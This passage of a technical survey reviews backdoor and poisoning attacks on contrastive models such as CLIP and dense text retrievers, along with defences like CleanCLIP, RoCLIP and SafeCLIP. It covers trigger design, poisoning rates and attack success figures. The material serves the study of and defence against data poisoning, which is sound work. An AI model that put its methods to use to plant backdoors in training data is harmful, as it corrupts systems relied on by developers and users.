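Without a defence, BadCLIP has almost no advantage in zero-shot classification. Its advantage appears after CleanCLIP, and both parts of the formula contribute to it. After CleanCLIP, the ASR was 74.5% with the text part alone, 65.2% with the image part alone and 87.6% with both. The remaining two points came from poisoning a chosen mixture of random images, images the model nearly mistook for bananas and images very unlike bananas.

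The linear-classifier results may help explain why some of Carlini and Terzis's backdoors worked only in zero-shot classification. An ordinary poisoned pair ties the trigger to captions about bananas, but a linear classifier is trained on photographs of bananas without those captions. Bansal and colleagues found that triggered images formed their own group in feature space, so they could be close to the banana captions and still far from the banana photographs. BadCLIP's image part moves triggered images towards the photographs, and its backdoor also works with a linear classifier. This explanation is still a guess, however, because Liang and colleagues tested BadCLIP's separate parts only in zero-shot classification.

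BadCLIP's attacker has more power than someone who posts captions. The attacker tunes the patch on the same model they then poison, controls the extra training and publishes the resulting model. Liang and colleagues say the method would also work as plain data poisoning, because it doesn't change how CLIP trains. But a victim who trained from scratch would have a different encoder, which might represent the patch as less similar to a banana.

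*BadCLIP++* claims a near-perfect attack success rate across five model architectures and 19 defences, with 0.3% of the training pairs poisoned. It argues that the backdoor persists because clean training and backdoor training push the weights in similar directions. Part of the method restricts how the weights move during poisoning, which an attacker who controls only the data can't do. The poisoning rate is also 30 times the 0.01% that Carlini and Terzis used, and would mean poisoning 1.2 million pairs in a dataset the size of CLIP's.

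### Refusing to trust the given captions

CleanCLIP repairs a model after it has been poisoned. Two other defences try to stop the model from learning the false pairs at all. Both rely on the model placing a poisoned image far from its caption early in training. If a photograph of a deer has a caption about a truck, for example, the model at first places the photograph near other photographs of deer and the caption near other captions about trucks.

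Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman introduced RoCLIP in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023). In every third epoch, RoCLIP ignores the captions that came with the images and pairs each image with the most similar caption in a changing pool equal to 2% of the dataset. In the other epochs it trains on the original pairs, and it augments images and captions throughout. When captions come from the pool, a clean photograph of a deer will usually get another caption about deer. A deer photograph poisoned with a false caption will probably get a caption about deer too, or a random one, which undoes some of what the model learned from the false caption.

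On one million pairs from Conceptual Captions, RoCLIP reduced the attack success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% (15 of 16 chosen images) to 12.5% (two of 16). The success rate of a patch backdoor fell from 78% to 0%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 9.6% to 6.6%, although linear classifiers on the same features did slightly better than before.

Much of this protection came from the augmentations. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, augmentation without the caption pool reduced the ASR of targeted poisoning from 75% to 12.5% and that of the backdoor from 42.3% to 0.3%. Adding the pool stopped the remaining targeted attacks but lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 67.1%. The original CLIP used random crops as its only augmentation, which suggests that some of its weakness to poisoning comes from that choice.

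The defence reduces accuracy more when attacks are stronger. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Yang and colleagues had to replace the captions every second epoch. That kept the success rate of targeted poisoning at 12.5%, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 35.0% to 21.3%. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* identifies a likely cause. Choosing a new caption by overall similarity overlooks details of the image and the text, so the defence can create wrong pairs of its own.

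The same three researchers proposed SafeCLIP in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023). It keeps the original pairs but decides when to believe them:

1. For five epochs, the program trains the image encoder only on images and the text encoder only on captions. Similar images gather together, and so do similar captions, but the model learns nothing from the pairing.
2. The program goes through all the pairs once with the CLIP loss and a learning rate a hundredth of the usual one. This is enough to connect large groups, such as dog pictures with dog captions, but too little to learn individual false pairs.
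3. It measures the similarity of every pair and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results. Pairs with a probability above 90% of belonging to the higher curve form the safe set.
4. It then trains with the CLIP loss on the safe set only. It continues to train on the other images and captions separately, updates the safe set after every epoch and enlarges it by 1% of the data each time.

In a dataset of one million pairs with a poisoning rate of 0.05%, or about 500 poisoned pairs, the first safe set contained 11.4% of the data. The poisoning rate inside it was 0.000375%, or less than one poisoned pair on average.

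The second step needs exactly one slow pass. Without it, about 12% of the poisoned pairs entered the safe set, because the model could not yet tell which captions fit which images. With two passes, nearly 7% did, because the model had begun to learn the false pairs. The learning rate mattered less, since raising it tenfold still left the attack success rate of targeted poisoning at 0%.

The table compares the two defences in Yang and colleagues' later experiments. Visual Genome is another set of captioned images. The poisoning rate was 0.05% for the targeted and patch attacks, and 0.15% for the blended trigger.

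| Dataset and attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, targeted | 93.75% | 0% | 0% |
| Conceptual Captions, patch | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Conceptual Captions, blended | 100% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Visual Genome, targeted | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Visual Genome, blended | 90.3% | 9.6% | 5% |
| Visual Genome, patch | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

The last row provides little evidence about either defence, because the attack failed even without one. The targeted attack on Visual Genome is the clearest example of an attack succeeding against RoCLIP.

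SafeCLIP also preserved accuracy much better than RoCLIP. After training on Conceptual Captions, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 19.4% without a defence, 18.2% with SafeCLIP and 5.8% with RoCLIP. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoCLIP, which trained for 24 epochs while the others trained for 48. Yang and colleagues trained it for less time because longer training would have made the attacks on it more successful.

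SafeCLIP also trains on images separately, which could give an attacker another way to plant a backdoor. The attacker could add a trigger to pictures of the target class and leave their captions correct, as in Saha and colleagues' patch attack, so that the model learns the trigger during image-only training. Yang and colleagues tried this at poisoning rates of up to 0.15%. After the early steps, 94.5% of the triggered images were outside the safe set, and the attack success rate with a linear classifier was 0%. They credit this partly to SafeCLIP's modified image pairing, which matches each image with its nearest neighbour from a pool of others and so prevents triggered images from clustering.

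However, a plain patch is one of the weaker attacks on image-only training. Composite images that exploit random crops would be a harder test. A trigger like BadCLIP's would also be a harder test, because SafeCLIP admits pairs based on their similarity and BadCLIP's patch makes an image more similar to its false caption.

### Can a filter find the poisoned pairs?

If poisoned pairs are unusually dissimilar, a trainer could try to discard them as outliers before training. This is hard because web captions often describe their images poorly, so many unpoisoned pairs are just as dissimilar.

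In an appendix on RoCLIP, Yang and colleagues tested a similarity filter under unrealistically favorable conditions. They trained for one epoch on one million pairs, when the gap between clean and poisoned pairs is widest, and set the similarity threshold knowing which pairs were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.005%, a threshold that removed 75% of the poisoned pairs also removed 15.7% of the clean ones, or about 157,000 pairs. Removing 95% of the poisoned pairs meant losing 38.1% of the clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a threshold that removed 75% of the poisoned pairs also removed 98.3% of the clean ones.

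The filter also failed to stop targeted poisoning. The attack still succeeded more than half the time after the filter removed 85% of the poisoned pairs, because a handful of remaining pairs is enough. A filter for CLIP therefore has to catch nearly every poisoned pair. SafeCLIP comes close by accepting a small share of the data at first and adding more as the model improves, so it can later accept clean pairs that it initially rejected.

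Bansal and colleagues tested Anti-Backdoor Learning, which identifies suspicious training examples and then makes the model unlearn them. It found 65% of the pairs with a patch trigger and 54% of those with a blended trigger, but the attack success rate stayed above 99% for both. When the triggered images had true captions, it found three of the 1,500 poisoned pairs. Those captions match their images, so the pairing doesn't show that the examples are poisoned.

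This kind of filter is even less effective against BadCLIP. Liang and colleagues used Anti-Backdoor Learning to remove 2,000 suspicious pairs and trained on the rest. The attack success rate was 70.0% for an ordinary patch and 89.0% for BadCLIP, whose poisoned pairs had similarity scores closer to those of clean pairs.

### Do the results hold on larger datasets?

CleanCLIP's main result also holds for a much stronger model. Bansal and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP, which had trained on 400 million pairs, by training it further on 500,000 pairs. CleanCLIP then reduced the ASR from 94.6% to 17% with 250,000 clean pairs. Liang and colleagues later got 17.1% with 100,000 clean pairs. Both figures are somewhat higher than the 10.5% for the model trained on three million pairs.

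The two groups measured different drops in zero-shot accuracy. It fell by 1.4 points in the first test, from 58.4% to 57.0%, and by five points in the second, from 58.7% to 53.7%. The drop seems to come from the further training itself, because accuracy also fell by about four points when Liang and colleagues applied CleanCLIP to a model with no backdoor.

Both tests introduced the poisoned pairs after the main training, as 0.3% of a small extra dataset. They therefore don't show what effect a few hundred false captions would have if mixed with 400 million unpoisoned ones from the start. The largest dataset that Carlini and Terzis poisoned from the start had 15 million pairs.

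RoCLIP and SafeCLIP have to run during the main training, so testing them at scale takes a lot of compute. Their results come from datasets of at most three million pairs, less than 1% of the size of CLIP's. On subsets of Conceptual Captions, SafeCLIP's first safe set became larger and cleaner as the dataset grew, especially between 100,000 and one million pairs. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that SafeCLIP would protect training on large datasets. But their undefended model reached only 19.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 60% for OpenAI's. A model as accurate as OpenAI's might separate false pairs from true ones more reliably, but Carlini and Terzis found that larger models learn a backdoor more easily.

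## Can an attacker ruin the encoder by making positive pairs too easy to match?

Backdoors and targeted poisoning leave the encoder working normally on almost every image. An availability attack, which has no trigger or target class, aims to make the encoder useless on ordinary images. It can do this by giving the encoder an easier way to match two views during training than learning what they show.

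*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) introduced such an attack, called contrastive poisoning. The attacker adds faint noise to the training images, shifting each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They can't change the labels, the architecture or the training program. By default they alter every image in the dataset, whereas most backdoor attacks alter 1% or less.

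To find the noise, the attacker trains an encoder of their own and solves:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{cl}}\big(f_\theta;\ \{x_i+\delta(x_i)\}_{i=1}^{B}\big)\right] \quad \text{with } \lVert\delta(x)\rVert_\infty \le 8/255$$

Here δ(x) is the noise for image x, θ is the encoder's weights, B is the batch size and L_cl is the contrastive loss. The attacker alternately adjusts the encoder and the noise to lower the loss, which the victim also tries to lower during training. When the victim trains on these images, the encoder can reach a low loss by detecting the noise in both views. This leaves little for training to correct, so the encoder learns little about what the images show, such as dogs or lorries.

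### Why the attacker must follow the noise through the augmentations

Like a backdoor trigger, the noise has to survive augmentation. Suppose it raises a pixel's red value by 8 and lowers its green value by 4. The usual conversion to greyscale multiplies red by 0.299 and green by 0.587, so the grey value changes by only 0.04 and the noise nearly disappears. Noise that raised red, green and blue by 4 each would survive the conversion, because the grey value would also rise by 4.

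The attacker therefore needs to know how changing a stored pixel affects the loss after augmentation. He et al. show that they can calculate this for all the usual augmentations, including crops, flips and colour changes. They trace the gradient from the loss back through the encoder and the augmentation to the stored pixels.

A later experiment suggests how much the augmentations used to compute the noise matter. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) used a supervised classifier to compute noise under different augmentations, then trained SimCLR on the noisy CIFAR-10 images. SimCLR reached 83.5% accuracy when the noise was computed without cropping, colour distortion or greyscale conversion, 58.7% when it was computed with greyscale conversion alone, and 52.4% when it was computed with all three. For a second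 kind of noise, cropping made the largest difference.

MoCo and BYOL complicate the calculation of the noise. They process one of the two views with a slow-moving second encoder, and ordinary training computes no gradient through it. An attacker who also omits this gradient learns how the noise affects one view's features but not the other's. He et al. compute the gradient through both encoders. MoCo and BYOL reach about 92% accuracy on clean data. With noise made separately for each image, the two-encoder calculation lowered MoCo's accuracy to 55.1% and BYOL's to 59.6%, while the simpler calculation lowered them to 74.8% and 79.9%.

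### Noise for each image and noise for each class

The attacker can compute different noise for every image or, if they have labels, one noise pattern for each class. The table shows the accuracy of a downstream classifier when the attacker and victim use the same contrastive method. He et al. trained this classifier on clean images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10: SimCLR | CIFAR-10: MoCo v2 | CIFAR-10: BYOL | ImageNet-100: SimCLR |
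|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 69.3% |
| Random noise of the same size | 90.4% | 90.1% | 90.7% | 67.5% |
| Noise for each image | 44.9% | 55.1% | 59.6% | 48.2% |
| Noise for each class | 68.0% | 61.9% | 56.9% | 55.6% |

Random noise does little damage, so the harm comes from the pattern rather than from lower image quality. The harm also extends to other tasks. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10 images, each with its own noise pattern, reached 43.1% accuracy on STL-10, compared with 78.2% for one trained on clean images.

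Noise computed for each image usually does more damage than class noise but depends more on the victim's method. When the attacker computed it with SimCLR, accuracy was 44.9% for a SimCLR victim but 82.0% for MoCo and 85.4% for BYOL. Class noise computed with BYOL reduced accuracy to between 56.9% and 61.8% for all three methods. The class patterns from different methods all look somewhat like chessboards, which He and colleagues suggest may explain why they transfer so well. However, a trainer can remove class noise by averaging the images in each class, as Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) point out in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*.

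He and colleagues conclude that MoCo and BYOL are harder to poison, because the noise has to make two views match through two different networks. The re-test by Liu and colleagues casts some doubt on this. When the image noise was computed on BYOL, a MoCo victim reached 38.4% accuracy, compared with 47.2% for a SimCLR victim.

### Evidence that the encoder matches the noise

When He and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with class noise, the alignment loss, which measures the distance between two views of an image, became far lower for noisy images than for clean ones. The encoder had learned to match noisy views without learning to match the underlying pictures. After training, it always gave two views of a noisy image nearly the same vector, but two views of a clean image could have a cosine similarity as low as zero.

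Wang and colleagues measured this difference for 16 attacks on CIFAR-10. Their alignment gap is:

$$\mathcal{AG} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\lVert g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(x))\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{noisy}}\lVert g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(x))\rVert^2$$

π and τ are two random augmentations, and g(·) is a feature vector of length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Contrastive poisoning had a gap of 0.55, so two noisy views were on average 0.275 more similar than two clean ones, and SimCLR's accuracy was 38.7%. A standard attack on supervised training had a gap of 0.05 and left accuracy at 89.0%.

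Across the 16 attacks, the gap and accuracy were strongly correlated (−0.82). But one attack reduced accuracy to 41.5% with a gap of only 0.17, so noise can also harm the encoder without making views much easier to match.

### Why supervised noise fails here, and the reverse

The standard supervised attack, error-minimising noise, also alternates between updating the model and the noise, but it uses a classifier's loss. The resulting noise forms a cluster for each class, so the classifier can tell the class from the noise and ignore the picture. Contrastive training has no class labels to predict. In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this noise, contrastive poisoning and their own method, TUE, on both supervised and contrastive training. For the last two rows, they made the noise with the same contrastive method that the victim used.

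| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.6% |
| Error-minimising | 14.7% | 89.8% | 89.2% | 91.4% |
| Contrastive poisoning | 92.6–93.5% | 47.8% | 44.2% | 30.4% |
| TUE | 10.0–10.7% | 52.4% | 63.4% | 35.6% |

Contrastive poisoning fails against supervised training when the noise is made for each image, because that noise does not reveal the image's class and the classifier still has to learn from the picture. He and colleagues found that noise made for each class, which does reveal it, reduced supervised accuracy to about 10%.

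TUE makes noise that differs between images but still forms clusters. It adds a term to the contrastive loss that averages this ratio over all pairs of classes:

$$\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{i,j}}$$

σ is the average distance of a class's noise from its centre, and d is the distance between the two centres. If both classes have a spread of 2 and their centres are 8 apart, the ratio is 0.5. Moving the centres 16 apart lowers it to 0.25. A low ratio lets even a simple classifier separate the classes by their noise. The table shows the price, which is a somewhat weaker attack on contrastive training, especially MoCo. TUE also transfers poorly in some cases. When Wang and colleagues made the noise with SimCLR, a BYOL victim still reached 79.5%.

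Wang and colleagues instead start from supervised attacks and replace the mild augmentations with contrastive ones. They found that when a classifier trains with contrastive augmentations, its InfoNCE loss falls along with its supervised loss. Noise made against such a classifier might therefore work against both supervised and contrastive training. Their first attack, AUE, is a version of error-minimising noise. Their second, AAP, trains a classifier on clean images and then adjusts the noise until the classifier assigns each image to the wrong class.

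| Dataset and noise | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 95.5% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, AUE | 18.9% | 52.4% | 57.0% | 58.2% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10, AAP | 9.2% | 39.1% | 40.4% | 43.3% | 42.1% |
| ImageNet-100, none | 77.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 62.2% | 65.8% |
| ImageNet-100, AUE | 5.1% | 5.2% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet-100, AAP | 14.4% | 20.3% | 14.5% | 24.8% | 16.6% |

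The supervised loss also takes less compute. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took under three hours on one graphics card, compared with 48 hours for contrastive poisoning with SimCLR.

However, these figures do not show that the encoder is useless. Wang and colleagues trained the downstream classifier on noisy images too, assuming the victim had no others. When they trained it on clean images, AUE and AAP lost much of their effect, while contrastive poisoning and TUE stayed about as strong. With AUE and AAP, the encoder still extracts useful features from clean images, but a classifier trained on noisy features can't use them well. Someone with a modest set of clean labelled images could recover part of the lost accuracy by training the classifier on them.

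The comparison between methods is also unsettled, because two groups each found the other's method weaker than its developers had. Liu and colleagues developed a rival method, Transferable Poisoning, which alternates between a supervised loss and a contrastive one on a shared encoder. In their tests on CIFAR-10, it kept accuracy at or below 41.7% for every kind of training, but Wang and colleagues measured 61.8% for a model trained with BYOL. Liu and colleagues found that contrastive methods still reached 61% to 63% on CIFAR-100 images with AUE noise, where Wang and colleagues had reported 12% to 19%.

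### Which augmentations restore accuracy?

He and colleagues tested defences with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, where clean data gives 91.8%.

| Defence | Accuracy with noise for each image | Accuracy with noise for each class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 68.9% |
| Cutout, which blanks out a square | 47.7% | 75.0% |
| Light blur | 47.8% | 87.9% |
| Heavy blur | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Weak random noise | 54.1% | 90.3% |
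| Strong random noise | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Adversarial training | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Matrix completion | 85.6% | 88.2% |

Adding weak random noise almost cancels class noise but recovers only nine points against noise made for each image. A trainer who doesn't know which kind is present would do best with matrix completion, an augmentation proposed by He and colleagues. It deletes a random quarter of the pixels and fills the gaps from the broad pattern of the remaining ones, which tends to erase fine detail such as the noise. Adversarial training, which teaches the encoder to give an image and slightly altered copies of it similar features, takes much longer and lowers accuracy on clean data.

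Blur worked better in Wang and colleagues' tests. A light blur raised SimCLR's accuracy from 52.4% to 69.1% with AUE noise, and from 39.1% to 76.7% with AAP noise. Cleaning the images with a diffusion model raised it to 83.1% and 80.8%, respectively. In supervised training, JPEG compression brought accuracy back to about 84% for both, but greyscale conversion did nothing, probably because the attacker had already applied it when computing the noise. An attacker who expected blur or matrix completion might do the same with those.

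### When the attacker owns the photographs

Many of these researchers see whoever adds the noise as the defender. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses "unlearnable examples" and "availability attacks" as names for the same technique, which it describes as a way to protect datasets from unauthorised use. He et al. cite a company that collected billions of face photographs without consent to build a recognition system. In *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (2024), which extends the idea to image-caption pairs, the "protector" alters the data and "hackers" train CLIP on it. In this view, matrix completion is a tool for the attacker.

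The technique suits someone who controls a whole dataset, such as a hospital that shares X-ray images. When 90% of the images in CIFAR-10 had noise made individually for them, SimCLR reached 59.1% accuracy, less than the 70.6% it reached when trained on only the clean 10%. When half the images had noise, it reached 83.7%, compared with 85.2% when trained on only the clean half. AAP is more fragile, since leaving 5% of the images clean raised SimCLR's accuracy from 39.1% to 76.8%.

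A person who adds noise only to their own photographs can't ruin an encoder that trains on millions of photographs from other people. At best, their pictures contribute little to it. They also can't change the noise once a collector has copied the photographs, while the collector can keep trying new defences and training methods. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) reports a training method that overcomes several kinds of supervised noise.

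## Do negative samples help the attacker or the defender?

The attacks described so far work mainly through positive pairs. Negative samples can weaken a backdoor, because training pushes poisoned items away from each other. But hard negatives can make a trigger more useful to the encoder, and in recommender systems the same push can get an unpopular product recommended to more customers.

### How hard does each negative push?

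Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Representation Learning*, use the same form of InfoNCE as He and colleagues. Writing Z for the whole denominator, the loss for one input is:

$$L = -\frac{s_{+}}{\tau} + \log Z, \qquad Z = e^{s_{+}/\tau} + \sum_{i} e^{s_{i}/\tau}$$

The strength of the push from one negative is the rate at which the loss rises with that negative's similarity to the input:

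$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{Z}$$

All negatives for one input have the same temperature τ and the same Z. The push from negative a is therefore stronger than the push from negative b by a factor of:

$$e^{(s_a - s_b)/\tau}$$

Suppose the input is a photograph with a trigger, and the encoder has begun to respond to that trigger. Another photograph with the same trigger might have a similarity of 0.8 to the input, and an ordinary photograph 0.1. At a temperature of 0.2, training pushes the input away from the triggered photograph e^3.5, or about 33, times as strongly as from the ordinary one. This factor is only about six at the temperature of 0.4 that Shi and colleagues used, and about 1,100 at 0.1.

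A single triggered negative can therefore matter in a large batch. Suppose an anchor has 255 negatives, of which one is a triggered image with a similarity of 0.8 and the other 254 are ordinary images with a similarity of 0.1. The triggered image is 0.4% of the negatives, but at a temperature of 0.2 it supplies about 12% of their total push.

This works against a backdoor, which needs triggered images to have similar vectors whatever else they show. The positive pair trains the encoder to detect the trigger, but the other triggered images in the batch act as negatives, which push the vectors of triggered images apart. Detecting the trigger is also enough to find an image's partner only if no other image in the batch has it. If ten images have the trigger, the encoder must use other features to tell them apart.

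How often poisoned images appear in the same batch depends on the batch size and the poisoning rate. In a batch of 256 images with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a poisoned image has a 72% chance of appearing with at least one other. At 0.01%, the chance is about 2.5%, so repulsion between them gives little protection against an attack that needs very few images.

CLIP's batches are much larger. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, a poisoned pair would appear with about three others even at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. But CLIP compares images with captions, so training would push a triggered image away from the other pairs' false captions, not directly away from their triggered images.

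### A direct test on text retrieval

The best direct evidence comes from an attack on dense text retrieval in *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024). In dense retrieval, one encoder turns a search query into a vector, another does the same for passages of text, and the system returns the passages whose vectors best match the query's. During training, a query and a passage that answers it form a positive pair, and other passages are the negatives.

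Long and colleagues used grammatical errors as the trigger. They added errors to 20% of the training queries and to the passages that answer them, but kept the pairings correct. They used 27 types of error found in English learners' essays, such as wrong verb forms and missing articles. They then added errors to 10,000 of the 21 million passages in the search collection (0.048%) to serve as the attacker's passages. The attack succeeds if a query with errors retrieves at least one of these passages, even an irrelevant one.

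This resembles Saha and colleagues' patch attack because the trigger appears on both sides of a correct positive pair. The attacker needs no access to the training program and doesn't know how the victim chooses negatives.

Long and colleagues tested two sources of negatives. In-batch negatives are the passages that belong to other queries in the same batch. Hard negatives are passages that BM25, a keyword-matching program, ranks as most similar to the query but that don't contain the answer. The table shows results on WebQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Accuracy is the share of clean queries with a correct passage among the top five results, and ASR (attack success rate) is the share of queries with an attacker's passage among the top five.

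| Negatives for each query | Accuracy, clean queries | ASR, clean queries | ASR, queries with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 51.1% | 0.1% | 3.45% |
| 127 in-batch, poisoned ones removed | 46.4% | 1.0% | 8.42% |
| 63 in-batch and 64 hard | 60.9% | 0.25% | 10.33% |
| 63 in-batch and 64 hard, poisoned ones removed | 58.0% | 7.2% | 50.10% |
| 127 in-batch and 128 hard | 59.7% | 0.3% | 12.50% |
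| 128 hard | 60.2% | 14.5% | 59.94% |

Hard negatives raise accuracy by about nine points, but training with them alone also raises the attack success rate from 3.45% to 59.94%. Mixing in some in-batch negatives lowers it to 10.33% with no loss of accuracy, so the mixture is a partial defence against this attack.

The protection may not extend to other datasets. With 127 in-batch and 128 hard negatives, the attack success rate ranged from 8.8% to 52.2% across five sets of questions, and WebQuestions had the second-lowest rate. The mixture should also protect less at a lower poisoning rate. At 20%, a query with 63 in-batch negatives is compared with about 13 poisoned passages, but at 1% it would usually be compared with none or one.

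Some of the lowest figures may not reflect the backdoor at all, because a query with errors can match a passage with errors even in a clean model. Long and colleagues don't report this baseline for the model in the table, but they do for Contriever, another retriever. Its top-five ASR for queries with errors was 1.6% when clean and 8.9% when backdoored.

Paraphrasing the query removes the trigger. When Long and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the queries in a smaller test, the attack success rate fell from 6.6% to 0.1%. They consider this defense impractical because the developer would have to expect such an attack and a paraphrase can change what the user asked.

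### Why do hard negatives make the attack stronger?

Long and colleagues attribute the difference to repulsion between poisoned items. In-batch negatives include poisoned passages, so training pushes a query with errors away from other passages with errors. Hard negatives come mostly from clean text, so they don't have this effect. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the poisoned passages from the negatives. With the 63 and 64 mixture, the ASR rose from 10.33% to 50.10%, close to the result with hard negatives alone.

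But the same removal raised the ASR of the in-batch setting only from 3.45% to 8.42%, even though about 100 clean negatives remained for each query. The absence of poisoned negatives therefore can't be the whole explanation. The negatives apparently also have to be hard.

A likely reason is that the encoder can tell the positive from easy negatives without relying much on the trigger. In InfoNCE, the pull towards the positive equals the combined push from the negatives, and both shrink as the positive's lead in score grows. Suppose the right passage scores 10 points above each of 127 unrelated passages, which is possible because these scores are not capped at 1. At a temperature of 1, the total push is about 0.006. If one lookalike passage scores only a point below the right one, the total rises to about 0.27, nearly 50 times as much.

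An encoder can distinguish a passage about Harry Potter from random passages by its topic, which leaves almost nothing for training to correct. Negatives chosen by BM25 are also about Harry Potter and use many of the same words, so the encoder must use finer differences to find the right passage. If the right passage contains grammar errors and none of the negatives do, the errors identify it perfectly.

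The trigger becomes a useful shortcut only if the negatives are trigger-free and similar enough that topic alone doesn't identify the match. This would explain why removing poisoned negatives adds 40 points in the mixed setting and only five in the in-batch setting.

The encoder also seems to learn a cruder rule, which is to favour passages with errors even when the query has none. With hard negatives alone, 14.5% of clean queries brought up an attacker's passage. In that setting, passages with errors appear almost only as right answers, and the training data has no clean query for which a passage with errors is wrong. In-batch negatives supply many such examples, and the clean-query ASR stays at 0.3% or below as long as the in-batch negatives include poisoned passages.

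This preference makes the attack easier to notice. When the model had trained only on hard negatives, 41% of clean queries returned an attacker's passage in the top 50 results. Long and colleagues conclude that hard negatives alone do the most harm and that the mixture hides the attack better.

Adding errors to some of the hard negatives could test this explanation. If the encoder uses errors as a shortcut, the ASR should fall sharply, because the errors would no longer identify the right passage. The existing comparison covers only one type of trigger and one small question set, with about 2,400 training questions, so its exact figures may not carry over to images.

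### Methods without negatives, and MoCo's queue

If repulsion between poisoned items protects the encoder, BYOL and SimSiam, which have no negatives, should be easier to backdoor than SimCLR. The image results are mixed. Saha and colleagues' patch attack was weaker with SimCLR than with BYOL or SimSiam in two later comparisons, but CTRL was stronger with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and weaker on ImageNet-100. These methods differ in much more than their use of negatives, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of negatives.

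Some strong attacks work about as well against SimCLR as against BYOL, including oracle poisoning on ImageNet-100 and the tuned trigger from *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*. Repulsion between negative samples may therefore hinder a weak attack but not stop one that links the trigger strongly to the target class.

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a MoCo queue of 50,000 vectors would contain about 250 poisoned ones, while a batch of 256 images would contain one or two. The average share is the same, but with the queue, a poisoned image is compared with poisoned negatives at practically every step. The queued vectors are fixed, so training adjusts only the current image's vector in response.

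This steadier repulsion doesn't seem to give MoCo better protection than SimCLR. In the ImageNet-100 tests in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, the patch attack succeeded more often with MoCo v2 than with SimCLR. Here too, the two methods differ in other ways, such as MoCo's second encoder.

The queue might be more useful to an attacker who controls the training code. They could write vectors into it directly, without any images, and each vector would act as a negative until newer ones replaced it. In a queue of 50,000 that receives 250 new vectors per step, each vector would stay for 200 steps. No published attack appears to have tried this.

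### Do false negatives weaken the encoder?

Negatives can also make an encoder more vulnerable to attack when nobody has poisoned it. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) studied adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image calculated to make a classifier misclassify it. The attacker makes these changes after training, and they work on a model with no backdoor.

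The argument is that training pushes false negatives, such as two photographs of dogs, away from each other, which spreads individual images evenly through the feature space. Dogs then cover a wide region close to the regions of other classes, so a small change to a photograph is more likely to move its vector across a boundary.

To test this, they trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with two contrastive losses, one that used labels to pull images of the same class together and one that used no labels. With labels, images of different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as images of the same class, compared with 1.19 times without labels. A strong attack that could change each colour value by at most 1 on a 0–255 scale reduced accuracy from 95.5% to 24.3% with labels and from 92.7% to 13.7% without them.

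They also compared published ImageNet models. The table shows each model's accuracy on clean images and under an attack that changes each colour value by at most a quarter of a unit. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a different type of network from ResNet-50.

| Network | Training method | Uses negatives? | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | No | 76.7% | 28.2% |
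| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | Yes | 69.0% | 10.9% |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | No | 75.3% | 11.7% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | No | 74.6% | 32.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | No | 81.1% | 59.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3 | Yes | 76.7% | 39.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO | No | 78.0% | 58.0% |

BYOL and DINO are about as robust as supervised models, while SimCLR and MoCo v3 are much less robust. SwAV is also fragile, even though it has no contrastive loss. It sorts images into groups and forces the groups to be the same size, which spreads the images evenly. This suggests that the even spread, which negatives also produce, causes the fragility. But different teams trained these models with different settings, so other causes are possible.

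Removing suspected false negatives helped the defender. Gupta and colleagues dropped any negative whose similarity to the input exceeded a threshold, which they lowered from 0.99 to 0.7 during training as the encoder improved. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the strong attack from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing just over half the gap to the 24.3% reached with labels. Clean accuracy also rose, from 92.7% to 93.5%.

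Finding false negatives without labels is error-prone. In *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation*, Huynh and Kornblith (2020) identified them with about 40% accuracy among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The encoder still improved when they dropped the suspected false negatives or treated them as extra positives.

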